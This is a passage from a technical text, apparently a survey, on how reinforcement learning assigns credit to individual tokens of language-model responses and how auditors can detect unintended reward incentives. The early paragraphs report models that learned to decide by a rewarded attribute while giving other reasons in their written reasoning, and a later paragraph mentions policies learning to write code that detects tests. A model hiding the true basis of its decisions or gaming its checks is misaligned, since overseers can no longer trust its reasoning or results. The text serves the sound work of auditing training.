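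Other vestiges are useful at first. Early in training, writing "the applicant is Canadian" may raise the reward by making approval more likely. Later the network may learn to decide directly from the application. The sentence then no longer affects the reward, and training doesn't push the network to drop it unless the reward penalises length. Coupling can also spread a phrase from problems where it helps to similar ones where it doesn't.

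*Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study published as a blog post, ran the loan experiment with a 7-billion-parameter chat model and simple hidden rules such as approving all Canadians. The model learned to decide entirely by the rewarded attribute but rarely named it in its reasoning. An auditor looking for the incentive in the reasoning would have found other explanations, even though GRPO-style training gives the same credit to the stated reasons and the decision.

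*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by cutting the reasoning short and checking whether the predicted answer changed. On some tasks, the trained models' answers hardly changed. The size of the effect after training correlated with its size before training (a rank correlation of 0.40), and training produced reasoning that affected the answer only on tasks where reasoning already did so. The models could solve many of the tasks without writing any reasoning, so reinforcement learning could raise accuracy without shaping the reasoning.

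## Credit from the likelihood ratio of a trained and a reference model

Even when every token of a response gets the same credit, training changes some probabilities much more than others. An analyst can measure the changes by running a response through the trained policy and the reference policy and comparing the probabilities that they give to each token. The score of token $t$ is

$$s_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

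This score, also called the *implicit token reward*, is the measured update over a whole training run, apart from the factor $\beta$. If training used a KL penalty and reached the best possible policy, the token scores in a response add up to its reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

### Recovering the reward from the best policy

With a KL penalty, training maximises the expected value of $r(x,y) - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $r$ is the scorer's own number. The best policy is

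$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

It multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the results add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

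Substituting this into the objective leaves $\beta\log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this formula to train a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, assumes that people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which many reward models also use. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the unknown $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels, and DPO can fit the policy directly by minimising

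$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(S_\theta(y_w)-S_\theta(y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $S_\theta(y)$ is the sum of the token scores $s_t$ of response $y$.

DPO can pick up unintended incentives too. People who judged by the flawed reward in the running example would prefer a right answer with "Certainly" to one without it 62 percent of the time, and a model trained with DPO on their choices would learn to use the word.

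Like GRPO, DPO gives all tokens of a response the same weight in its gradient, positive in the preferred response and negative in the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* treats the whole response as a single action and doesn't say what the individual token scores mean. *From r to Q* (April 2024) supplied a meaning. Write $s$ for a prefix, $a$ for the next token and $s'$ for the prefix with that token added. The *Q-function* $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total that the best policy can expect from adding $a$ and continuing, with the KL penalty counted. $V^*(s)$ is the corresponding value of the prefix before the choice of token. In these terms,

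$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\beta}, \qquad Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s) + V^*(s').$$

So the raw next-token scores of the optimally trained model are a Q-function, up to a shift at each prefix. Combining the two equations gives the score of a single token:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s).$$

When the token scores are summed over a response, the intermediate values of $V^*$ cancel. $V^*$ is zero at the end of the response and $\beta\log Z(x)$ at the prompt, so the sum is $r(x,y)-\beta\log Z(x)$.

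In the "Certainly" example with $\beta=0.5$, the best policy has these probabilities and scores:

| Token | Reference probability | Trained probability | Score | Value credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly" | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.35 | +0.4 |
| Other opening | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.15 | −0.1 |
| Right answer | 0.50 | 0.88 | +0.28 | +0.5 |
| Wrong answer | 0.50 | 0.12 | −0.72 | −0.5 |

For "Certainly" and a right answer, the scores add up to $0.352+0.283=0.635$. This equals the reward minus $\beta\log Z$, which is $1.5-0.865$.

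The scores differ from the value credits because they are based on a better policy's continuations. Value credit compares expected rewards under the original policy, which is right half the time. $V^*$ is higher because the trained policy answers better, so a right answer is a smaller gain and a wrong answer a larger loss. With a stronger KL penalty, the trained policy stays closer to the reference, and the scores approach the value credits.

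When the penalty is weak, a word can have a small score even if the reward strongly favors it. At $\beta=0.04$, the strength used in *DeepSeekMath*, the best policy would open almost every response with "Certainly". But a probability can't rise above 1, so the word's score can't exceed $0.04\times\ln 5$, or about 0.06. The bonus shows up instead in the scores of the alternatives, which are −0.44.

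### What the scores leave open

The equation for a single token has the form of potential-based shaping, with $V^*$ as the potential. Suppose one scorer adds the 0.5 as soon as "Certainly" appears, and another adds it at the end of any response that began with the word. Both lead to the same best policy and therefore the same token scores. A high score means choosing the token leads to more reward, but the analyst can't tell from it which part of the text triggered the reward.

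Differences between alternatives at the same prefix are more informative, because $V^*(s)$ cancels. "Certainly" scores 0.5 more than another opening, which is exactly the hidden bonus, and a right answer scores 1 more than a wrong one, which is the reward for correctness. The difference between openings equals the bonus because the opening doesn't affect the chance of a right answer. If it did, the difference would also include that effect.

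A score of zero isn't neutral either, so a negative score isn't always a penalty. The average score over tokens drawn from the reference policy is $-\beta$ times a KL divergence, so this average is negative whenever training has changed the policy. For the opening token in the example, it is about −0.05. *From r to Q* uses this fact to explain why DPO often makes even the preferred responses less likely. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on those responses first, and any move away from that model lowers their average score. In the paper's runs on summaries of Reddit posts, the scores of both preferred and rejected responses fell while the difference between them grew.

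The formula also can't show whether training reached the optimum. According to *From r to Q*, every language model is the best policy for some token-level reward, so any two models yield a full set of scores. If training stops early, a score can have the right sign but the wrong size. For example, if a short run raises the probability of "Certainly" only from 0.20 to 0.25, the word scores 0.11 and leads the alternatives by 0.14 instead of 0.5.

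### From coloured tokens to measurements

The first evidence that such scores can locate credit was visual. *From r to Q* trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on human preferences between summaries. One test post was about a job interview in which the writer was offered \$38,000 for an entry-level position. The researchers took a correct summary and made a second version that changed the offer to \$250,000 and the job to a management position. They then coloured each token by its score. The two errors stood out, while the scores of most other tokens changed little, even between the errors.

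The paper presented this as a qualitative sign and called for larger studies. The result is impressive because the model was trained only on comparisons of whole summaries, yet its scores marked the specific errors. But the researchers already knew where the errors were, and a few coloured examples can't show how often the scores highlight something irrelevant.

Later examples were less encouraging. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, found that DPO gave nearly uniform scores to the tokens of both responses to a question asking for the first of five numbers in descending order. The scores were lower for a few errors, such as the wrong answer "13", but did not capture subtler differences. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, found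 that DPO gave high scores to line breaks in both a right and a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem and failed to pick out key amounts of money. They attribute this to the policy, which can be confident and wrong when it is not yet optimal, and to noise from the reference model.

The high scores on line breaks may also come from the training data. Chen and colleagues collected their training solutions from nine models of different sizes and labelled them by correctness. If the stronger models also formatted their solutions differently, line breaks would have predicted correctness, and the high scores would reflect a real incentive that nobody intended. The coloured example isn't enough to distinguish this from noise, and an auditor would face the same difficulty.

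Jiang and colleagues tried to make the credit more precise in two ways. They had a stronger language model edit each rejected response just enough to make it good, so that the two versions differed mainly in the words that affected quality. They then gave the differing tokens extra weight in training, especially those to which the policy assigned low probability. On held-out comparisons, their method, DPO-BMC, ranked the preferred response higher 73.60 percent of the time, against 72.19 percent for DPO. The average difference in score between the two responses was 0.74 with DPO-BMC and 0.54 with DPO.

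These figures describe whole responses, and a response's total score can be right even when the scores of its tokens are wrong. Chen and colleagues found direct evidence of this mismatch by training a separate network, Q-RM, to score tokens without also having to generate text. On the school problems, the DPO scores ranked whole responses more accurately than Q-RM did, but Q-RM's token rewards produced better results in reinforcement learning. Across two mathematics benchmarks, a 3-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO was right 48.0 percent of the time with the DPO scores, 52.6 percent with Q-RM, and 46.7 percent with a single score per response. Under the simpler REINFORCE algorithm, the DPO scores did slightly worse than the single score, at 47.6 against 48.6 percent.

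The results of Jiang and colleagues also suggest that which responses are compared matters more than how tokens are weighted. On question answering, DPO averaged 61.3 percent. The extra weights alone raised this to 62.5 percent, the edited pairs alone to 63.4 percent, and both together to 65.1 percent. When two responses differ in dozens of irrelevant ways, the preference data do not show which difference led to the preference, and no formula applied afterwards can recover it.

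### The highest-scoring tokens change during training

An audit early in training would need the important tokens to stand out before the run is over. In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with DPO on 2,000 comparisons and scored the tokens in the same 200 samples at 15 points in the run. They ranked the tokens by the absolute value of their scores. Only 56 percent of the top-ranked tokens were the same early and late in training.

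Zhao and colleagues' method replaces the raw score with a learned credit. A tiny network computes the credit from the size of the score and the reference model's entropy at that position, and the method lets the trained model move further from the reference on tokens with more credit. In a separate run, the top fifth of tokens by learned credit overlapped by 33.6 percent between the early and final stages. Two random selections of a fifth would overlap by 20 percent, so the early ranking only weakly predicted the final one.

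Some of this instability is noise. Over the second half of training, the scores fluctuated most at positions where the reference model was unsure of the next token (a rank correlation of 0.86). These positions also tend to receive the largest updates, so many of the tokens an auditor is most likely to notice have unreliable scores. Averaging a word's score over many responses should help, because fluctuations at single positions would largely cancel and a consistent incentive would remain.

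Zhao and colleagues suggest that odd results such as the high-scoring line breaks reflect early training rather than a lasting flaw in the score. Their rankings did become more stable as training continued, but a stable ranking can still favor the wrong tokens. Chen and colleagues had trained their DPO model for a full pass through the data, so early training doesn't obviously explain its high-scoring line breaks.

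Zhao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with credit computed once, about 4 percent of the way through training, and then frozen. The model won 41.2 percent of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, barely more than the 40.8 percent for ordinary DPO. Continually updating the credit raised the win rate to 50.6 percent, but the average response grew from 1,837 to 2,215 units on the benchmark's length measure, and the score on another test, MT-Bench, fell from 8.2 to 6.9 out of 10. Most of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 remained after a correction for length. Still, a method that gives more freedom to the tokens the policy has already changed most could also speed up the learning of an unintended habit.

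### Why implicit rewards lean on particular words

A DPO-trained model can serve as a reward model for whole responses by adding up its token scores. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares such *implicit* reward models with the usual *explicit* kind, which use one extra layer to compute a score from the network's hidden state at the end of the response. Both kinds were trained from the same language models, on the same comparisons with the same loss, so they differed only in how they computed the reward.

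Their theory follows one gradient step on a single comparison, with the hidden states held fixed. Let $h$ be the hidden state of a new response, and $h_+$ and $h_-$ those of the preferred and rejected training responses. The explicit reward of the new response changes in proportion to

$$\langle h,\, h_+ - h_-\rangle .$$

The new response gains if its hidden state is more like the preferred response's than the rejected one's. Hidden states tend to encode meaning, so a paraphrase of the preferred response usually gains as well, even if the two share no words.

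The change in an implicit reward is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new response and one from a training response. Each pair contributes the same coupling as in a GRPO update, with the sign reversed for tokens of the rejected response. Raising a token's probability also raises the probability of the same token in similar contexts, and often lowers the probability of tokens that could have replaced it. Raising "Certainly" can therefore lower "Of course", although a reader would see little difference between them.

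Razin and colleagues analysed an extreme case with fixed hidden states and one-token responses. They proved that an implicit reward model's accuracy at ranking tokens absent from its training data stays at 50 percent, however long it trains. An explicit reward model can rank those tokens correctly if the hidden states are well organised.

They then tested paraphrases in practice. Four small language models learned to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed, with four hand-written versions of each. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original wordings perfectly. The explicit models also ranked the reworded versions perfectly, but the implicit models were right only about 2 percent of the time, far worse than guessing. The implicit models had learned to favour the wording of agreement in a way that made other expressions of agreement score below disagreement.

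Results on ordinary data were less extreme. The researchers trained both kinds on two datasets, starting from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. For general chat, the changed wordings were paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish, and the new subjects were mathematics and code. For mathematics, the changed wording came from another mathematics benchmark, and the new subjects were chat and code. These are the average accuracies in percent:

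| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Changed wording | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | New subjects | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Changed wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | New subjects | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Implicit models did clearly worse when the wording changed but as well or better on new subjects, so "poor" is too broad. The paper doesn't explain their advantage on new subjects.

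Razin and colleagues tested a rival explanation for the weakness, that an implicit model must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They used a graph puzzle in which checking an answer is much easier than finding one. The implicit models picked out correct answers in 99.3 percent of test cases, slightly more than the explicit models, but could not write a single correct answer. Further controls ruled out the reference model and the use of hidden states from the middle of the response as the main cause.

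This sensitivity helps an auditor when the comparisons favour one particular word, which an implicit model is well suited to picking up. But if they favour flattery in any wording, the model may credit mainly a few stock phrases, so that other forms of flattery look harmless. And if developers plan to train with an explicit reward model, a DPO model fitted to the same comparisons is only a rough approximation, because the two models may have learned to reward different things.

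### A pilot run as an audit

The likelihood ratio requires a model already trained on the signal under examination, so it can reveal an unintended incentive before the main run only through a pilot, such as a small model or a short run. The choice of pilot depends on the suspected source of the incentive. DPO on the preference data tests the comparisons, while reinforcement learning against the actual reward model or verifier also tests for flaws that the scorer has added.

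A pilot can reveal incentives that its own outputs rarely show. Suppose the reference policy uses the rewarded opening only 1 percent of the time, with the same bonus of 0.5 and $\beta=0.5$. After full training, the opening would still appear in only 2.7 percent of responses, which a reader of samples could easily miss. Its score would be 0.49, higher than that of the more common "Certainly". An analyst can compute this score for any text, including text that neither model would normally write, but has to think of the right text to test. The pilot must also have learned the exploit, and training reinforces a rare feature only weakly at first.

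Searching for responses that have high probability under the trained model can exaggerate what it has learned. *From r to Q* shows that, for an optimal policy, this amounts to searching for high reward, with a penalty for text that is unlikely under the reference model. In its summarisation experiment, keeping the five most promising partial responses at each step raised the win rate by 10 to 15 percent. Keeping more than five made obvious a preference for length that was tolerable in ordinary samples. The summaries became extremely long and the win rate fell, which the paper takes as a sign of over-optimising the learned reward.

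What a pilot learns may still differ from what the reward favours. Text that merely accompanied success, or that became more likely through coupling, can get a positive score even though removing it would leave the reward unchanged. Text that the reward does favour can score near zero if the reference policy already produces it often. If the reference policy opens 99 percent of responses with "Certainly", that word can score at most 0.005 at $\beta=0.5$, however large its reward bonus.

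*TLRS-DPO* (2026) uses the ratio to decide which tokens need correction in training, but describes it as the "local deviation" between the two models. That is also the safest interpretation for an audit. A large deviation is a reason to test the token against the scorer itself, especially if the same word stands out across unrelated prompts and in repeated pilots.

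## Credit from telling the model the outcome

Computing the likelihood ratio between a trained model and a reference model requires a training run, but another comparison needs only one model. The policy computes the probability of each token in a finished response twice, first after the ordinary prompt and then after a prompt that also contains the outcome, the reference answer or the grading rule. If the added information changes a token's probability a lot, the token may be related to the outcome.

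### Hindsight probability

Let $s$ be a prefix, $a$ the next token and $r$ the reward that the finished response receives. Take all the responses that the policy would write from $s$ and that earn the reward $r$. The *hindsight probability* $h(a\mid s,r)$ is the share of them that continue with $a$. Bayes' rule relates it to the ordinary probability:

$$\frac{h(a\mid s,r)}{\pi(a\mid s)} = \frac{p(r\mid s,a)}{p(r\mid s)}.$$

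The right-hand side is the factor by which the token makes the outcome more likely, and its logarithm is the token's *hindsight credit*. *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) traces the idea to a 2019 paper by Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues.

A token that makes failure more likely also gets positive credit when the response fails, so the sign shows only whether the token fits the outcome. To find out whether it helps, one has to weight the outcomes by their rewards, which gives the value credit:

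$$\text{value credit of } a = \sum_r p(r\mid s)\; r\,\Big(\frac{h(a\mid s,r)}{\pi(a\mid s)} - 1\Big).$$

For "Certainly" this sum is +0.4, as before. With a right-or-wrong reward, comparing the two outcomes is enough. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value*, show that

$$\log\frac{h(a\mid s,\text{right})}{h(a\mid s,\text{wrong})} = \operatorname{logit} p(\text{right}\mid s,a) - \operatorname{logit} p(\text{right}\mid s),$$

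where $\operatorname{logit} p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This rises with the chance of a right answer, so it ranks the possible next tokens in the same order as value credit.

### What the prompt discloses decides what gets credit

In the running example, the hindsight credit of "Certainly" depends on how precisely the prompt states the score:

| Information added | Credit of "Certainly" | Credit of the answer after it |
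|---|---|---|
| The response scored at least 1 | 0 | +0.69 (right) |
| The response scored 1.5 | +1.61 | +0.69 (right) |
| The response scored 0.5 | +1.61 | +0.69 (wrong) |

A score of at least 1 means only that the answer was right. One in five right responses opens with "Certainly", the same as for all responses, so the word gets no credit. A score of 1.5 requires both "Certainly" and a right answer. Telling the model that the score was 1.5 therefore raises the word's probability from 0.2 to 1, for a credit of $\log(1/0.2) = 1.61$, and the right answer's from 0.5 to 1, for a credit of $\log(1/0.5) = 0.69$. An auditor who told the model only whether the answer was right would conclude that the word earns no reward.

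The last row shows why hindsight credit has to be used together with the reward. A wrong answer after "Certainly" gets as much credit as a right one, because a score of 0.5 is as rare as a score of 1.5. In both cases the credits add up to $\log(1/0.1) = 2.30$, which depends only on how rare the score is.

These figures assume that the policy can predict exactly which responses get which score. A real policy can't do this for an unfamiliar scorer, so a score alone, such as "this response scored 1.5", would give it little information. Practical methods therefore usually provide something more informative, such as a reference answer or an error message.

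### Entropy caps the credit but gives no direction

Averaged over all outcomes and tokens, hindsight credit equals the *conditional mutual information* between the next token and the reward, a measure of how much one reveals about the other once the prefix is fixed:

$$I(a; r\mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{r\mid s}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(h(\cdot\mid s,r)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big] \le H(a\mid s).$$

The upper limit $H(a\mid s)$ is the entropy of the next token, which also affects the size of updates. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* proves the inequality. It holds because a hindsight probability can't exceed 1, so a token with probability $p$ can get a credit of at most $\log(1/p)$, and the average of $\log(1/p)$ is the entropy. The average credit reaches this limit when the prefix and the outcome together determine the token. In the example, this happens for the opening if the prompt gives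 the exact score, since each of the four scores occurs with only one kind of opening. The average credit is then 0.50, the same as the entropy.

The limit applies to the average credit, so single tokens can exceed it, as "Certainly" does with 1.61. A rare exploit can exceed it by much more. If the policy used "Certainly" only 1 percent of the time, the entropy would be 0.06, but the word could still get a credit of $\log 100 = 4.61$. This is one more reason for an audit to include low-entropy positions.

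Entropy depends only on the options available before a choice, so it is the same whether the choice turns out good or bad. The reward has to determine whether a token becomes more or less likely. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* tested entropy and reward together by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model on one class of tokens at a time: high- or low-entropy tokens from right or wrong responses. With right responses, training on low-entropy tokens helped early but soon levelled off, and it needed 5.5 times as many steps as training on high-entropy tokens to reach the same accuracy. High-entropy tokens also gave faster progress with wrong responses, by a factor of about 1.5. These results fit the entropy limit, but they also fit the simpler explanation that tokens the model is confident about get small gradients.

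### A separate replay for each reward

Computing exact hindsight probabilities for a language model would take an enormous number of sampled continuations. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) instead puts the successful outcome into the prompt and uses the model's resulting probabilities as estimates. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) applies a similar comparison to training with several rewards at once. Its method, MRTPO, uses the comparison only to locate the relevant tokens, and the reward determines whether training makes them more or less likely.

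One of their tasks is to turn a question into a database query. One reward checks the format of the response, another whether the query runs, and a third whether its result matches that of a reference query. The baseline, GDPO, standardises each reward within the group and gives every token the sum. In one training response, the only error was the column the query selected. The credit for format and for running outweighed the penalty for the wrong result, so GDPO rewarded the whole query, including the wrong column.

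MRTPO writes down what each verifier checks against: the required format, the database's error message or the reference query. It then replays the response after two prompts. One contains all of this information, and the other leaves out the part that belongs to reward $k$. Because the rest of the text is identical, any difference in the predictions comes from that one part. The relevance of token $t$ is

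$$q_{k,t} = \sqrt{\mathrm{JS}\big(p_t^{\text{all}}\,\Vert\,p_t^{\setminus k}\big)/\ln 2},$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions. The relevance is 0 if the two predictions are the same and 1 if they have no token in common. The advantage for reward $k$ is then multiplied by

$$w_{k,t} = (1-\beta) + \beta\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k},$$

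with $\bar q_k$ the average relevance in the response and $\beta = 0.5$. These weights average 1, so the response keeps its total credit.

Suppose the advantages for the three rewards are +0.5, +0.5 and −0.8. GDPO gives every token their sum, +0.2. Now suppose the wrong column is five times as relevant as the average token to the third reward and irrelevant to the other two. Its weights are then 0.5, 0.5 and 3, and its advantage becomes $0.25 + 0.25 - 2.4 = -1.9$ before a final rescaling.

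Another response queried a table called "telefone" that did not exist. Removing the error message from the prompt changed the predictions mostly at that name, while removing the reference query changed them at the selected column and the join condition.

MRTPO raised average accuracy on the database task from GDPO's 67.3 percent to 68.6 for a 3-billion-parameter model, and from 71.6 to 73.2 for a 7-billion one. On IFBench, which tests instructions with constraints unseen in training, the gains were 2.4 and 3.2 points. In a task where models call external tools, final accuracy was close to GDPO's, but the smallest model learned the required format much faster with MRTPO. After ten training steps, it used the format in 97 percent of cases, compared with 2 percent under GDPO.

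Zhai and colleagues also shuffled the weights among the tokens of each response, and the gain on the database task disappeared. The gain therefore depends on which tokens get more credit, not just on uneven weighting.

### Looking for credit in the wrong place

An auditor could use such a map to look for unintended incentives by marking the tokens that are meant to determine the reward, replaying the responses with and without the verifier's information, and checking whether the large changes fall on those tokens. If disclosing a test file mainly made the policy more likely to write code that detects the tests, the map would reveal an exploit before training reinforced it.

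Zhai and colleagues could calibrate the credit map because they knew which part of a response each instruction checker reads. For 192 responses from each of two models, they removed one constraint at a time from the prompt. When a response satisfied the constraint, about 30 percent of the total change fell on the part the checker reads, which made up about a tenth of the tokens. For a required closing phrase, about 40 percent fell on 4 percent of the tokens. The change is concentrated on the expected tokens, but about 70 percent of it falls elsewhere even when the checker works as intended. Credit outside the expected tokens is therefore normal, and is suspicious only if it keeps falling on the same word.

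The map also reflects only the information in the prompt. Suppose the bonus for "Certainly" comes from a bug in the answer checker. The reference answer gives no evidence of the bug, so the word would probably get a relevance near zero and a weight near 0.5. MRTPO would roughly halve the push towards the word, and the map would not reveal the problem. Including the checker's source code in the prompt might expose the bug, if the policy can interpret the code well enough to change its predictions.

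Some rewards can't be replayed because there is no information to disclose to the model. Zhai and colleagues give response length as an example, and length is a common unintended incentive.

### Large changes often fall on interchangeable words

*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) tested whether such changes follow the outcome at all. It replayed each of 400 solutions to mathematics problems twice, once with a prompt that called the solution brilliant and correct, and once with a prompt that called it terrible and wrong.

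True hindsight probabilities would have to move in opposite directions. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\pi(a\mid s) = p\,h(a\mid s,\text{right}) + (1-p)\,h(a\mid s,\text{wrong}),$$

so a token that is more likely than usual in right responses must be less likely than usual in wrong ones. In the test, between 8 and 10 percent of tokens changed noticeably under both prompts, and 91 to 96 percent of those moved in the *same* direction. The model was reacting to the presence of a verdict far more than to its content.

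The largest changes were in words such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "But", which a writer could replace without altering the argument. The changes were very small for digits and mathematical operators.

The extravagant wording did not cause this. He and colleagues repeated the test with other prompts and examined every token in the vocabulary whose probability clearly changed under the positive prompt. With a neutrally worded verdict, only 5 to 6 percent of these tokens changed in the opposite direction under the negative prompt, compared with 19 to 21 percent when the prompt contained a complete right or wrong solution. The more specific information helped, but most changes were still in the same direction under both prompts.

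In another experiment, researchers told the model the correct answer and let the direction of the resulting change override the reward for the tokens that changed most. This reversed the sign of the advantage for only 1.5 to 5 percent of tokens, yet every run collapsed within about 30 updates, and the models ended up repeating words like "the" and "but".

The paper's method, CSCR, keeps the direction set by the reward and reduces the weight of the most sensitive tokens by up to 20 percent. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49.0 percent with GRPO to 53.7 percent for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and from 71.2 to 73.3 percent for a 4-billion-parameter one. When the maximum reduction was 50 or 100 percent, training collapsed, perhaps because these words still keep the text coherent. Oddly, increasing the weight of the same tokens by up to 20 percent also beat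 GRPO, though by less, so the gain can't come only from suppressing useless words.

CSCR gives sensitive tokens less credit and MRTPO gives them more, yet both papers report improvements. The most likely explanation is that they measure sensitivity to different things. CSCR uses a verdict on a long mathematical argument, which doesn't identify any particular token, while MRTPO uses a reference query, which contains the column that the response should have selected. MRTPO also compares two prompts that differ only in that information, while CSCR compares a prompt with a verdict to one without.

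*RLCSD* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this explanation. Adding a correct solution to the prompt changed log-probabilities by an average of 0.263 for style words and 0.083 for numbers and mathematical symbols. Subtracting the change caused by an *incorrect* solution in the same template shifted the emphasis towards mathematical content. But in He and colleagues' comparison, training with the resulting signal beat GRPO by less than half a point on average.

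Nguyen and colleagues suggest averaging the token scores over each response before relying on them, to check whether right responses outrank wrong ones. They used the scores to train gpt-oss-20b, an open model, on mathematics. Another model wrote a helpful and a misleading explanation for each response, and the score compared the token probabilities under the two. On a 2025 competition, right responses outranked wrong ones 50.5 percent of the time, which is chance level, and adding the scores to the reward cut accuracy from 64 percent to between 24 and 34 percent. On biology questions, where a Qwen3 model was given the correct answer instead of explanations, right responses outranked wrong ones 81 to 92 percent of the time, and training on the token probabilities raised accuracy by 27 to 28 points. The two experiments differed in model, subject and method, so it is unclear which difference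 mattered.

For an audit, this check should use the reward itself instead of correctness, because scores that perfectly separate right from wrong answers could still miss the bonus for "Certainly". The probability of surface wording like this also shifts when almost anything is added to the prompt, so a large change means little unless it disappears when the prompt contains a different outcome in the same format.

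### Grading rules as the added information

When a response must meet several written criteria, called a *rubric*, each criterion can serve as the added information. *CoCA* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the result on each criterion to set the sign and total of that criterion's credit, and uses the change in the model's predictions only to distribute the credit among tokens. This improved average scores in medicine and science by 4.2 percent over ordinary rubric training. Training the policy to imitate the predictions it makes when the rubric is in the prompt lowered the average from 55.3 to 50.4. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) skips the replay and trains a separate network to match criteria to tokens.

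*Using Experience Twice* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the policy compare its own attempts at a task, without seeing their rewards, and then write several candidate rubrics. The method keeps the rubric whose scores best match the ranking by reward, and adds a small multiple of the resulting log-probability difference to each token's advantage. On simulated household tasks, success rates were 12.1 and 3.4 points higher than with GRPO for the two models tested. The selected rubric could also help an auditor find unintended incentives. If the reward favoured "Certainly" and one candidate rubric mentioned polite openings, that rubric would tend to be selected, and the auditor could read the incentive in plain words.

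## Credit from the change in expected reward

Changes in a token's probability, whether they come from training or from telling the model the outcome, are indirect evidence of what a reward favours. A more direct method estimates how much reward the policy can expect before a token and how much it can expect after it. The *value* of a prefix $s$ is the average reward of the responses that the policy would write from there:

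$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\mid s\big].$$

The value credit of the next token $a$ is $V(s,a)-V(s)$, where $(s,a)$ is the prefix with that token added. *OPPO* (2026) treats this difference as the ideal advantage for a single token. At the end of a response nothing is left to chance, so the value there is the reward itself. With $s_1$ for the prompt and $s_{t+1}$ for the prefix after token $t$, the intermediate values cancel:

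$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big] = R(x,y)-V(x).$$

In the "Certainly" example, the values are:

| Prefix | Value | Value credit of its last part |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 0.6 | |
| "Certainly" | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| Other opening | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| "Certainly", right answer | 1.5 | +0.5 |
| "Certainly", wrong answer | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Other opening, right answer | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| Other opening, wrong answer | 0.0 | −0.5 |

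When a response opens with "Certainly" and gives the right answer, its credits add up to 0.9, which is the reward of 1.5 minus the starting value of 0.6. The credits for the two openings differ by exactly the hidden bonus of 0.5, as the likelihood-ratio scores do. An auditor can find the bonus this way by running only the policy and the scorer, without training a model or guessing what to disclose in a prompt. However, the estimate has to use the reward the scorer gives. Most studies of mathematical reasoning count right answers instead, which gives "Certainly" a value credit of zero.

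Value credit also has a ceiling. The value of a prefix is an average over the possible next tokens, so if the policy chooses $a$ with probability $p$, then

$$V(s,a)-V(s) = (1-p)\big(V(s,a)-\bar V_{\text{other}}\big),$$

where $\bar V_{\text{other}}$ is the average value after the alternatives. For "Certainly" this gives $0.8\times 0.5 = 0.4$. With rewards between 0 and 1, a token that the policy was 99 percent sure to write can't have a credit of more than 0.01 in either direction.

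### A network that predicts the reward

PPO's extra network, the *critic*, reads a prefix and outputs an estimate of its value. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) describes the simplest way to train it. The critic is trained to predict, from every prefix of each sampled response, the reward that the response received, with squared error as the loss. The prediction that minimises this error is the average reward from that prefix, which is its value.

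The next step turns the critic's values $V_\phi$ into credit. For each token, PPO computes

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_\phi(s_{t+1}) - V_\phi(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is zero except at the last token, which receives the whole reward and has no value after it. *Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE) then adds up the differences from that token onwards, with a weight that shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ at each step:

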